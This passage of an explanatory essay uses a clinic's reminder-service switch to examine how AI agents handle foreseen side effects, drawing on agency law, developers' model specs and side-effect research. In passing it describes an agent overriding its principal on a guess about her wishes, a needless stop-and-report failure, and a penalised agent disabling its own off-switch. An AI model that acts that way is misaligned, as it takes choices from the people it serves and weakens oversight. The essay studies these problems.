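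The legal answer has limits as a model for software. Authority is mainly about whether the agent's acts count as the principal's and whether the agent has kept to the terms of the relationship. It doesn't determine what the clinic owes its patients, and a human agent who wrongs somebody can be liable even if the principal authorised the act. The Third Restatement also treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. So the manager could not tell a patient that her software had exceeded its authority, as she might say of an employee. The test in section 2.02 is useful here as an account of reasonable interpretation, however the law eventually treats AI agents.

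### Trying to do what she wants

A well-known definition of AI alignment comes close to the legal test. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. He compares it to a human assistant who is doing their best but may misunderstand an instruction, not realise that an action has a bad side effect, or not realise that the operator would consider a particular side effect bad.

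The clinic's agent cannot use the excuse that it did not realise the side effect existed, since it foresees the missed appointments. It may not know exactly how much the manager would mind, but it has no reason to think she wouldn't mind at all. If it moves everyone without saying anything, it is hard to describe it as trying its best to do what she wants, unless "what she wants" means only what she said.

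Christiano illustrates the phrase with an assistant that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. He still considers this assistant aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wants and was only wrong about what that was. The example covers an assistant's mistakes about the operator, whereas at the clinic the operator is mistaken about the world.

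Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. If he asks a friend to mix the liquid with tonic, he believes this is what he wants, but in fact he wants gin. Hardly anyone would say that a friend who knowingly mixed the petrol was trying to do what he wanted. For the same reason, an AI that always followed its operator's own view of what she wants would be a bad assistant.

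Working out what the manager wants in light of the facts is harder than in the petrol case, where the man has one relevant aim and the fact settles how to achieve it. The manager wants to save money and also wants patients to turn up. These aims conflict for the 60 people with landlines, and no further fact about the phone system determines how much of one she would give up for the other. She may not have a preference yet. If she forms one only when somebody tells her about the landlines, the agent cannot discover it in advance, and an agent that acts on "what she really wants" is partly making the choice for her.

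Christiano's definition offers an answer, although it changes the question to whether the AI should ask. An aligned AI that is unsure of its operator's preferences still tries to do what she wants, and it decides whether to ask based on how important the matter is to her, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. The manager has no view about landlines, but she probably has a view about how an assistant should handle an awkward discovery, and most managers would want to hear about this one before Friday. She already has that preference, and it doesn't depend on what she would eventually decide about the 60 patients.

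Christiano acknowledges that this definition is loose. An agent that sincerely believed the manager hated interruptions could move all the reminders without telling her and still count as aligned. The patients also matter only as far as she wants them to. If she truly did not care about missed appointments, an agent that moved everyone would be perfectly aligned with her, and whether it should do so is a separate moral question.

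### Double effect when two parties share the action

The doctrine of double effect can justify causing a harm that is merely a foreseen side effect of a legitimate end, but it is hard to apply to an agent that goes ahead despite the missed appointments. The doctrine was made for one person who has a purpose, foresees a harm and weighs the two. At the clinic, the manager has the purpose but did not foresee the harm, so she needs no excuse from the doctrine. The agent did foresee it, but the good effect to be weighed against it belongs to the clinic.

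If we consider the manager and the agent separately, 60 patients can lose their reminders without anyone having decided that this was worth $80. The manager can honestly say she didn't know, and one could defend the agent by saying the decision wasn't its to make. American law closes much of this gap for human agents. In dealings with third parties, courts generally treat a principal as knowing what an agent knows when those facts are material to the agent's duties. A clinic whose receptionist knew about the landlines could not usually plead ignorance to a patient. This rule, which lawyers call imputed knowledge, settles who is responsible afterwards, but it doesn't change the fact that nobody weighed the lost reminders against the $80 beforehand.

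The manager has a practical reason to weigh the saving against the missed appointments herself, apart from her authority over the budget. The agent knows how many patients will lose their reminders and roughly how many appointments they will miss, and it can tell her this in two sentences. She knows how much $80 a month matters to the clinic this year, whether she has already promised the saving to the owners, and whether she would rather cut something else. Explaining the clinic's finances and priorities to the agent would take her much longer, and she wouldn't know which parts were relevant.

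Employees weigh small foreseen harms all day, which is some reason to let the agent weigh them too. A delivery driver who blocks somebody's gate for two minutes does not phone the depot first, and the employer would be annoyed if he did. But the employer knows that drivers block gates and has left the matter to them, whereas the clinic's manager doesn't know about the landlines and so has not left them to the agent.

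One might also let the agent refuse to act because a harm is too great, but not let it go ahead because it judges the harm small enough. Double effect permits a person to accept a harm for a sufficiently serious reason of her own. Nothing in it lets an agent accept a harm to strangers for its principal's purpose when the principal doesn't know about the harm. An agent that declines decides less on the principal's behalf than one that goes ahead, but the difference shrinks when declining also causes harm. If the old contract ended on Friday and nobody received reminders until the switch was complete, an agent that waited for the principal's answer would foresee harm to every patient. Someone would then have to weigh one harm against the other, and if the principal could not be reached, only the agent could do it.

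### The developers' written rules

Companies that build AI models have published their own answers, and none adopts the permissive reading. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires a model to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording. The model should also take into account the plausible preferences of others, including third parties.

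For longer tasks, OpenAI required the model and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy", which sets out the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, such as spending money, and when the model must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, says it will assume a preference for non-stop flights, and asks whether this is right. Afterwards, it may not go outside the scope without asking, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

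This resembles the strict reading, except that the user accepts kinds of effect in advance. OpenAI warned that a scope so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything. An agreed scope also doesn't settle the clinic case. The manager said "all", so moving the 60 patients is well within scope. She and the agent couldn't have listed the loss of the landline reminders as an acceptable side effect on Monday, because neither of them knew about it.

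A separate rule covers side effects within the scope. The model should minimize them, especially irreversible ones, and prefer approaches that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. It should also avoid "bad surprises", which OpenAI defined as unexpected, lasting harms that the user might not have intended to be in scope. The missed appointments fit this definition well because the manager doesn't expect them, patients cannot get missed slots back, and she may well not have meant to include them.

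At the clinic the two rules conflict. Minimizing side effects suggests leaving the 60 patients on the old service, but the agreed scope includes moving them, and keeping them there means another bill. OpenAI's email example suggests a way to resolve this. A user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional messages. The good response offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the messages instead of deleting them, then asks whether the user agrees. The model doesn't treat the explicit request to delete as final, but it also doesn't switch to archiving without asking.

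Where uncertainty remains, the 2025 text allows reasonable assumptions if the result would be acceptable across the plausible possibilities. In this variation on the hypothetical reading, the agent doesn't need to predict what this particular manager would say, only to find an action she would accept under any of the preferences she is likely to have. Moving everyone else on Friday and holding back the 60 patients until she replies would meet this condition, because the delay costs less than $3 a day and she can end it whenever she likes.

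OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as considerations to balance against others, such as finishing the task quickly and well, rather than as mechanical rules. The essay also argues that greater intelligence won't replace written guidance, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

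*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a passage that addresses the danger in the hypothetical reading. In it, OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions only literally and against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to "overlooked consequences" and raise them when appropriate. But the user still has to make the choice, however confident the model is about what they will decide. So when deciding whether to mention the landlines, an agent may imagine the manager's reaction, but it may not treat that reaction as her approval.

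In one of the new examples, a user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI considers it wrong to place the order without comment, and also wrong to add a note about the allergy without asking, because that passes private information to a restaurant. The model should ask before ordering. thezvi finds the example odd, since pad Thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with that allergy would be unlikely to order it. Still, the example rules out silently taking a precaution as well as silently causing harm, so the clinic's agent would be wrong to leave the 60 patients on the old service and say nothing.

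Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who gives broad permission, asking the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, and the model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. In another case, a user has allowed the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the bank details can still be a reason to stop. The London limits also still apply, even when crossing them would benefit the user.

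The revision also changed the rule on side effects, which used to be at "root" level, where users and developers cannot override it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now a user-level principle with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. Users can override such a principle, but only explicitly. The change may matter little, because users could already say which side effects they accepted, though thezvi regretted it. It makes no difference for the manager, who never mentioned landlines and so did not override the rule. It would matter if she had told the agent on Monday not to bother her about side effects, because it would then be fair to ask whether she had accepted this one.

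Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than the Model Spec does. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider a person's deeper goals and unstated standards as well as the immediate request. Claude should stay within what its principals have asked and authorised, flag a course of action that seems mistaken, and respect their final decision. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid taking high-stakes actions on its own initiative that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. This last rule uses predictions of what principals would say only to limit what Claude may do.

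The constitution is also more explicit than OpenAI's 2025 text about the drawbacks of stopping. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working while it waits, for example by making its choices clear and easy to reverse. The constitution recommends special caution just before a destructive action, when pausing is most likely to be worthwhile. At the clinic, that moment comes on Friday, just before the agent moves the 60 patients, and the agent has had since Wednesday to ask.

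Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for uninstructed harms than for instructed ones. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to an effect the principal never considered. The manager told the agent to move the reminders, but she gave no instruction about the missed appointments this causes. If the agent counts that harm as instructed, it is held to the lower standard because of a decision she didn't make. It seems better to count an effect as instructed only if the principal knew of it. The missed appointments would then fall under the higher standard until somebody tells her about the landlines.

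Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the guidelines have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. A user asking for a lie about a death in the family is an easy case. It is harder to say how an agent should respond when a large, legitimate saving comes with modest harm to a few strangers, the manager is away, and the deadline is Friday.

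## Leaving unmentioned things unchanged, and choosing what to ask about

A cautious agent could leave alone everything the manager has not mentioned, do as much of the task as that allows, and ask her only about changes that would let it do better. Zhang, Durfee and Singh turned this idea into a planning algorithm in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). The algorithm follows the strict reading of an instruction, but always allows the agent to keep things as they are.

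### Free, locked and unknown

The agent describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean, and sorts them into three groups. It may change free features, such as its own position. It must never change locked features, such as the condition of a priceless vase the user has warned it about. The rest are unknown because the user has not told the agent whether each is free or locked. Until she does, the agent treats them as locked.

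In the paper's example, a user tells a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and would dirty it. The robot could instead go through an open door, either push one of two boxes aside or take longer to walk round them, and then open a second door. The boxes may hold something fragile, and the user may want the second door to stay shut. The carpet, the boxes and the second door are all unknown features.

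The agent finds its best plan with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a total subject to constraints. A state s is one complete setting of all the features, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that state. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The program chooses the numbers x(s, a), which say how often the agent expects to take action a in state s, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. It maximises the total reward,

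Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

subject to two constraints:

- for every state s′, Σ x(s′, a′) over all actions a′ equals γ · Σ x(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a) over all s and a, plus 1 if s′ is the starting state;
- x(s, a) = 0 for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

The constraint on arrivals lets the agent act in a state only as often as it gets there, so a solution cannot include rewards from states that no route reaches. The constraint on features enforces safety by ruling out any plan that passes through a forbidden state, even briefly. A robot that opened the second door and closed it again would still violate this constraint.

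At the clinic, the manager's instruction allows the agent to change the service for patients with mobile phones. It doesn't settle whether the 60 landline patients should get a reminder, because the manager wrote "all" without knowing about the landlines. The best plan under the rule moves everyone else and saves $320 a month.

### Choosing the question

A user would soon tire of questions about every unknown feature, so the algorithm looks for those that could matter. It first assumes that all of them are free to change and finds the best plan, which crosses the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which gives the route that moves the first box and opens the second door. Locking the carpet and the first box gives the route past the second box, and locking the carpet and both boxes gives the route around them. No best plan ever touches the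 building's third box or third door, whatever the user might say, so the robot never needs to ask about them. The four remaining features have 16 possible combinations of locks, and the algorithm has to solve only five of them.

Now suppose the robot may interrupt the user once, with a question about at most k features. Let Q be the set of features it asks about and C the set that the user really considers free. After her answer, the robot may change the features that are in both. Call the value of its best plan at that point u(Q, C). The regret of asking Q when another question Q′ would have been better is u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C), and the maximum regret is the worst case:

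MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)].

The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. To calculate the maximum regret of asking about a set of features Q, the algorithm only has to check the plans it has already found. For each plan that needs permission to change at most k features, it works out how much worse the robot would do if it were free to change those features but had asked only about Q.

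The paper gives no times for the routes, so suppose the carpet takes 10 seconds, the route past the first box 14, the route past the second box 16, the walk round both boxes 20, and a long detour that changes nothing 30. With k = 2, the best question is about the carpet and the second door. In the worst case, the carpet is locked but the first box and the second door are free, so the robot walks round the boxes in 20 seconds when it could have taken 14, a regret of 6. If it asks about the carpet and the first box instead, it has to take the 30-second detour for the same user, a regret of 16. If it asks about the first box and the second door, the regret could be 20, because it might take the detour when the carpet was free.

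This method doesn't require the agent to predict the user's answer. An agent that finds it convenient to believe she would say yes gains nothing from that belief, because it can't change the feature until she answers. The drawback is that the method gives unlikely answers as much weight as likely ones.

The agent saves the clinic $320 a month without permission and $400 with it, so its maximum regret is $80 a month if it asks nothing and zero if it asks about the landlines. It therefore knows before writing to the manager that her answer is worth at most $80 a month to the clinic. This calculation leaves out the six missed appointments. The lock protects the patients completely while the manager is silent, but once she says yes, the agent gives them no weight.

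The result also depends on how the agent sorted the features. Suppose it had marked the sender's number as unknown too, because she never mentioned it. Moving any patient changes the number, so the restrained plan would move nobody and save nothing. If the agent may ask about only one feature, a question about the landlines has a maximum regret of $320, because her permission is useless while the number is locked. A question about the number has a maximum regret of zero. So the agent would use its one question on the number, which no manager cares about, and never ask about the landlines. The algorithm works well only if the agent already has the common sense to put trivial features in the free group.

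### Ten carpets on a grid

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials, each on a 6 by 6 grid with 10 carpets placed at random. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, has to reach a switch in the top right, and can move only north, east or northeast. The penalty for crossing a cell is zero if it is carpeted and a random amount between 0 and 1 otherwise. Crossing carpets therefore lowers the robot's total penalty, but it does not know which carpets it may dirty. The left column and top row never have carpets, so one route is always safe. Before moving, the robot can ask one question about k carpets.

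They compared their algorithm with five alternatives: checking every possible question about the relevant carpets, building up a question step by step with a greedy method, picking relevant carpets at random, picking any carpets at random, and not asking. They scored each method on a scale where 0 meant the question with the smallest maximum regret and 1 meant a question that tells the robot nothing useful.

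The new algorithm always matched the exhaustive search, which became much slower as k grew. The greedy method was faster than both and did well with small questions, but fell behind with larger ones. Once k came close to the number of carpets, every method that asked did well, because there was little left to choose. The advantage was largest when all 10 carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four.

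The new algorithm was certain to beat the others because it minimises exactly what the score measures. The informative results are the size of the gap and the time saved. In a fairer test, the researchers gave each carpet a fixed probability of being free and measured average regret instead. The new algorithm still beat the greedy one except when that probability was very low, where asking rarely helps, or close to 1, where the greedy method's optimism is usually correct. All the users were simulated, so the experiment provides no evidence about how people answer.

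### When every plan changes something

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the agent already has, but sometimes the agent doesn't have one. Suppose the old company refuses to keep an account for only 60 patients, so that any switch leaves them without reminders. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with this case. Its robot must reach its goal, because otherwise it could satisfy every constraint by standing still. The robot asks about one feature at a time and stops when it has found a safe plan or proved that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user that it cannot do the task safely.

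The robot aims to find an allowed route, or learn that there is none, with as few questions as possible. Suppose one route changes features 1 and 2 and another changes features 1 and 3. The robot thinks feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free to change, and features 2 and 3 each have a 60% chance. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because both routes need it and a single "no" rules them both out. The more obvious strategy of picking the route most likely to be allowed, then asking about its feature most likely to be free to change (2 or 3), takes 2.24.

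Finding the ideal order of questions gets slow when there are many features, so the 2020 paper uses a shortcut. The robot can prove that no safe plan exists by finding at least one locked feature in every candidate route. It can prove that one exists by finding at least one free feature in every minimal set of features that would block all the routes if locked. The shortcut is to ask about the feature expected to make the most progress towards both proofs at once. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, this took almost as few questions as the ideal order. With 14 carpets, computing the ideal order took about 41 seconds per question. Unlike the 2018 algorithm, this one needs a probability for each answer, but a bad estimate only leads to extra questions for the user, because the robot still changes nothing without permission.

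Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) object in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that a robot which stops when side effects are unavoidable is no use to someone who would accept some damage to get the task done. If pushing a box round a rug takes ten times as long as pushing it over the rug, the owner may prefer a little dirt. In their method, the agent puts the task first and the user sets a slack, which is how far the result may fall short of the best possible in order to reduce side effects. At the clinic, a slack of 20% of the saving would be $80 a month, enough to keep all 60 patients on the old service. A slack of 10% would cover about 30 of them, if the old company charges by the patient. The manager can set the slack once instead of answering a question for each feature, but she sets it before she knows which side effects it will prevent.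 Saisubramanian and colleagues intend the method only for tolerable harms.

They also object that methods like the one in the 2018 paper assume the agent already knows about the side effects. This is a serious limitation for a robot that has never learned what mud does to a rug, but much less so for the clinic's agent, which has worked out what will happen to the landline patients.

### What the method takes for granted

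Still, Zhang and colleagues assume the agent knows much more than one side effect. Their agent has a complete and correct model of the world, including what every action does to every feature, and the guarantee that it changes nothing without permission holds only inside that model. If the clinic's agent had not checked the phone numbers, its model would not have included the landlines, and it would have moved all the patients without breaking a rule. The Diplomacy experiments showed that language models also mispredict what happens when several people act, so a real agent will have gaps of this kind. A poorly chosen question is a much smaller problem, because the agent leaves unchanged whatever it fails to ask about.

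The method also assumes that the user's answers are right. In the model, she has already decided which features are free and which are locked, and the question only reveals her decision. This fits the example of the boxes, where the user knows what is in them and the robot does not, but at the clinic the agent has the information. The manager has no opinion about landlines until the agent asks, and her answer will depend on how the agent describes them. "May I change the reminder channel for 60 patients?" sounds like a formality and doesn't mention landlines. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that an agent and a person may not understand the world in the same way, and that how best to ask people such questions is largely an open problem.

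The labels "free" and "locked" are also too coarse, because a manager who would accept the missed appointments to save $400 might refuse them to save $80. An agent that told her the price and side effects of each option and let her choose would get a better answer than one that asked for permission.

Finally, the method treats the features as independent, so the agent learns nothing about one feature from the manager's answer about another. Taken literally, this would mean asking 60 questions, one for each patient. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that the user is bound to treat alike, such as a set of similar boxes. Grouping the patients would work if all 60 had routine check-ups, but would go wrong if one was due for a life-saving infusion. Permissions can also interact. In the paper's example, a user doesn't mind open doors inside the house as long as the outside doors stay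 shut. The manager might likewise agree to drop the phone calls or to stop sending letters, but not both for the same patients.

### Penalising impact instead

Other researchers tried to avoid side effects without asking anyone, by penalizing the agent for changing the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent's total reward at each step as r − β · d, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. With a suitable β, an agent will go round a vase to avoid breaking it but will still break eggs to make an omelette, because otherwise it gets no reward for the omelette.

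What counts as leaving things unchanged depends on the baseline and the measure of change. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where an agent on its way somewhere else takes a dish off the belt so that a hungry customer cannot eat it. At the clinic, such an agent would have a reason to stop patients from cancelling their own appointments.

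The baseline could instead be the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. That removes the interference but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the intact vase counts as a deviation, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. They also simulate what would follow in each case to catch delayed effects.

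Their measure is relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, it asks how easily the agent could get there now and how easily it could have got there from the baseline, then averages the losses:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0),

where R(x; s) is close to 1 if the agent can get from x to s quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all, and |S| is the number of states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one. A cruder measure, which only checks whether the agent can return to the baseline, penalises both equally.

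*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalised this to attainable utility preservation, which penalises the agent whenever an action changes how well it could achieve a set of additional goals. If Qi(s, a) is the most it could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, the penalty is Σ |Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, do nothing)|. The agent divides this by a scaling term, multiplies it by a strength λ and subtracts the result from its reward. The additional goals can work even if they are random. In one small grid world, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner.

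The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so that an agent has no reason to gain abilities, for instance by avoiding shutdown. But the simplest version failed a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. It compared the two choices only one step ahead, before shutdown would have happened. With the discount rate in those experiments, this made the penalty about 250 times too small for a goal of staying switched on. Versions that simulate further ahead can take the shutdown into account.

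*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes several remaining problems with penalizing an agent for its side effects. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step can discourage the agent from preventing harm that its earlier actions would cause. A robot that has to open the front door to go shopping is penalized, as soon as it opens the door, for the vase that the wind will knock over, so it gains nothing by closing the door behind it. Penalties also don't distinguish good effects from bad ones. If a chemical plant's controller loses points for every kilogram of waste, it may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. The strength of the penalty is also hard to tune, since a small reduction can take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing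 something unsafe.

They point out that almost every action changes the world in many small ways. The better an agent predicts those changes, the larger the penalty it expects for any action, and the stronger its reason to do nothing. Making its predictions worse would be a poor remedy, because it needs them to avoid harm.

Researchers still use these penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of the attainable utility preservation penalty while the agent operates, with a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This deals with part of the tuning problem, but a long-run rate is little help in deciding whether this agent should move these 60 patients on Friday. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask a person, which fits the clinic better.

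### Effects on what other people can do

Counting changes gives the patients and the sender's number equal weight. Klassen and colleagues point out that a planner can recognise the effects its user missed only if its model can represent things such as oil spills or landlines. They therefore want researchers to build models that record more of an action's effects than its purpose requires. They also suggest monitoring a plan as it runs to track which side effects have occurred or may occur.

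An agent can recognise an effect without knowing whether it is bad. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) bases this judgement on what the effect does to others. The planners it describes can minimise the number of facts that change, the number of other agents' goals that become impossible, or the number of other agents' existing plans that stop working.

Their main example is a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, and neither can cross the oil. The truck can clean up to three cells. If it ignores the animals, it changes 17 facts beyond its goal and blocks all three of the animals' goals. If it minimises changed facts, it changes only 13 but still blocks all three goals. If it minimises blocked goals, it blocks only one. In another of their test problems,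 the plan that changed the fewest facts made one of the others' goals impossible, while the ordinary plan left them all possible. Planning for the truck took half a second when the planner ignored the animals and 38 seconds when it protected their goals.

At the clinic, a planner that protects goals would allow all 60 patients to be moved, because each can still keep the appointment without a reminder by writing it in a diary. But some of them plan to wait for the phone to ring, and a planner that protects plans would count those patients. Protecting plans would also show the agent why the landlines matter and the sender's number doesn't, a distinction that Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes as given.

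To do this, the planner needs a list of what other people want and how they pursue it. Klassen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and acknowledge that protecting the listed goals could disrupt unlisted ones. The method also considers only what others can do right after the agent finishes, not what they do while it is acting or what they might want much later.

None of these planners consults the user, so the truck decides which animal loses out. Klassen and colleagues point to Zhang's questions as one alternative. Another, from earlier work by others, is to produce several different plans and let the user pick. She may notice something wrong with a plan that the planner misses, and so avoid an effect that its model cannot represent. The clinic's agent could offer the manager two plans: move everyone and save $400, or move all but 60 and save $320. Choosing between two plans takes only a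 little more of her attention than answering yes or no.

### When no answer comes

If the manager has not replied by Friday, an agent that treats unknown features as locked makes the partial switch already described, in which only the 60 patients wait. The agent can do slightly better by taking steps it can undo. Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension with revertible features, which the agent may change as long as it restores them by the end, such as by closing a door it opened. Asking the user whether the door may stay open is then hardly worth her time, because closing it takes one extra step. In their trials with this extension, the new algorithm asked about the door and the carpet, while the greedy method used its question on two different permissions for the same door. At the clinic, some of the 60 patients will have no reminder due for several weeks. The agent could move them on Friday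 and, if the manager still hasn't answered, move them back before their reminders are due.

This only works if the agent can reverse the step. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that marks a wall, which someone else may have to repaint. If the old company takes a fortnight to reopen an account, or charges for it, the agent should leave those patients' accounts unchanged as well, because saving a few dollars doesn't justify the risk of discovering a problem too late.

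The agent can also wait too long. If the manager never reads the message, the 60 patients stay on the old service, and after a year the clinic has paid $960 that she never decided to spend. The agent should ask again after a while, say how much the delay has cost so far, and perhaps try a deputy who has the authority to answer. Zhang and colleagues leave the case of robots that answer to more than one user for future work.

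Waiting is a safe default only if nothing else changes in the meantime. The 2020 paper assumes that features keep their values unless the robot changes them. Lindner and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing probably causes a crash. Few office tasks are like that, but many involve something that runs out while the agent waits.

Take again the case where the old contract ends on Friday, so waiting harms every patient, and suppose the manager is away until Tuesday. No plan keeps every feature unchanged, so the linear program has no solution, and the 2020 robot would stop and report the problem to someone who won't read it for four days. Stopping is the worst choice here, and the agent should instead move the patients the new service can reach, which the manager asked for and which harms none of them.

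The 60 landline patients will still lose their reminders on Friday unless someone steps in. If side effects are measured against a world where the agent never acted, the agent incurs no penalty for this loss, because it would have happened anyway. That calculation is correct, but it doesn't justify leaving the patients without reminders if the agent can easily prevent it. If the agent is already allowed to pay the old company's bills, and the company will extend the contract for those patients by a month, the agent can buy the extension for $80, which keeps the manager's options open and ends automatically. If the agent isn't allowed to spend money, it can send the receptionist a list of the landline patients with appointments in the coming week, so that someone can phone them.

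## What to tell the principal, and when

All these stopgaps leave the real decision to the manager. She can only make it if she learns about the landlines, and she has no reason to go looking. Patients, clients and people selling property are often in the same position with the experts they hire, so courts and professional bodies have had to decide what an expert must tell people who haven't asked.

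### The duty to inform a principal

Under section 8.11 of the Third Restatement of Agency, a human agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal certain facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know. The duty applies if the agent has reason to know that the principal would want the facts, or if they are material to the agent's duties. It does not apply if sharing them would violate a superior duty to someone else. The principal can narrow the duty by saying what she does not want to hear about.

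DeMott (2015), *Defining agency and its scope*, helps explain why the duty exists. DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, not a substitute for her. The principal keeps the power to give new instructions while the work is under way, but that power is of little use if she doesn't know there is a reason to use it.

A human employee in the clinic agent's place would have to speak up. Most managers would want to know that 60 patients are about to lose their reminders, and the fact is material to the job because it affects what "all" should mean. The exception to this duty is for information the employee must keep confidential for someone else. If he also kept the new text company's books and so knew it was nearly bankrupt, he might have to keep that to himself. Nobody has a similar claim to keep the landlines secret.

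Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that it is unclear what an AI agent "knows". This makes section 8.11 harder to apply to software, even as an analogy. The problem is smaller when the agent has written down its prediction before acting, as the clinic's agent has.

In *Wilkens Square v. W. C. Pinkard & Co.* (2009), the Maryland Court of Special Appeals judged whether a fact was important by asking what a reasonable person in the principal's position would want to know. A seller had refused to pay its broker $226,321.67 in commission for selling an office building in Baltimore. The broker had been under contract to help the eventual buyer look for other properties, and the seller said it should have been told at the outset. The court disagreed, even though the seller insisted it would have wanted to know. The seller had learned of the contract after the first round of bids and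 sold to that buyer anyway.

The court contrasted this with an older case, *Sellner v. Moore* (1968), in which a broker told a seller that he had received the buyer's deposit when he had paid it himself. The broker lost his commission for not disclosing this, because the seller was lending the buyer the rest of the price and a buyer who could not raise the deposit might not repay the loan. The same fact would have mattered much less to a seller receiving the whole price in cash.

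People who test AI agents have started to use these duties, but they don't always include the duty to volunteer information. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five duties from the Restatement into events that a program can check for in a negotiating agent's log. Its measure of candour counts false claims, such as misreporting an offer to the principal, so a true report that left out the landlines would not count against the agent.

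### What a patient has to know

Medicine has the most developed rules on what to volunteer. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a 19-year-old with severe back pain was left with permanent disabilities after spinal surgery. He had not asked about the risks, and the surgeon had told his mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a doctor has to volunteer what a patient needs to decide intelligently, whether or not the patient asks. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to have the treatment, given what the doctor knows, or ought to know, about this patient's circumstances.

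British courts took much longer to reach this view. Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in Scotland in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to produce babies with large shoulders. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), there was a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her this, although Montgomery said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was delivered twelve minutes after his head appeared. He was starved of oxygen, and he has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm. A planned caesarean would have avoided the injuries.

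The obstetrician said she rarely discussed this risk because the chance of serious injury to the baby was very small and most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. The Scottish courts accepted her silence, partly because some responsible doctors would have done the same and partly because Montgomery had raised general worries but not asked about specific risks.

The Supreme Court rejected both reasons. Doctors have special skill in estimating risks, but deciding which risks to run with one's own body is not a medical question, so professional practice cannot determine what a patient is told. The judges also thought it unrealistic to expect a patient to ask about a risk she did not know existed. They kept the American test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would be likely to consider it significant. Doctors must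 also tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments.

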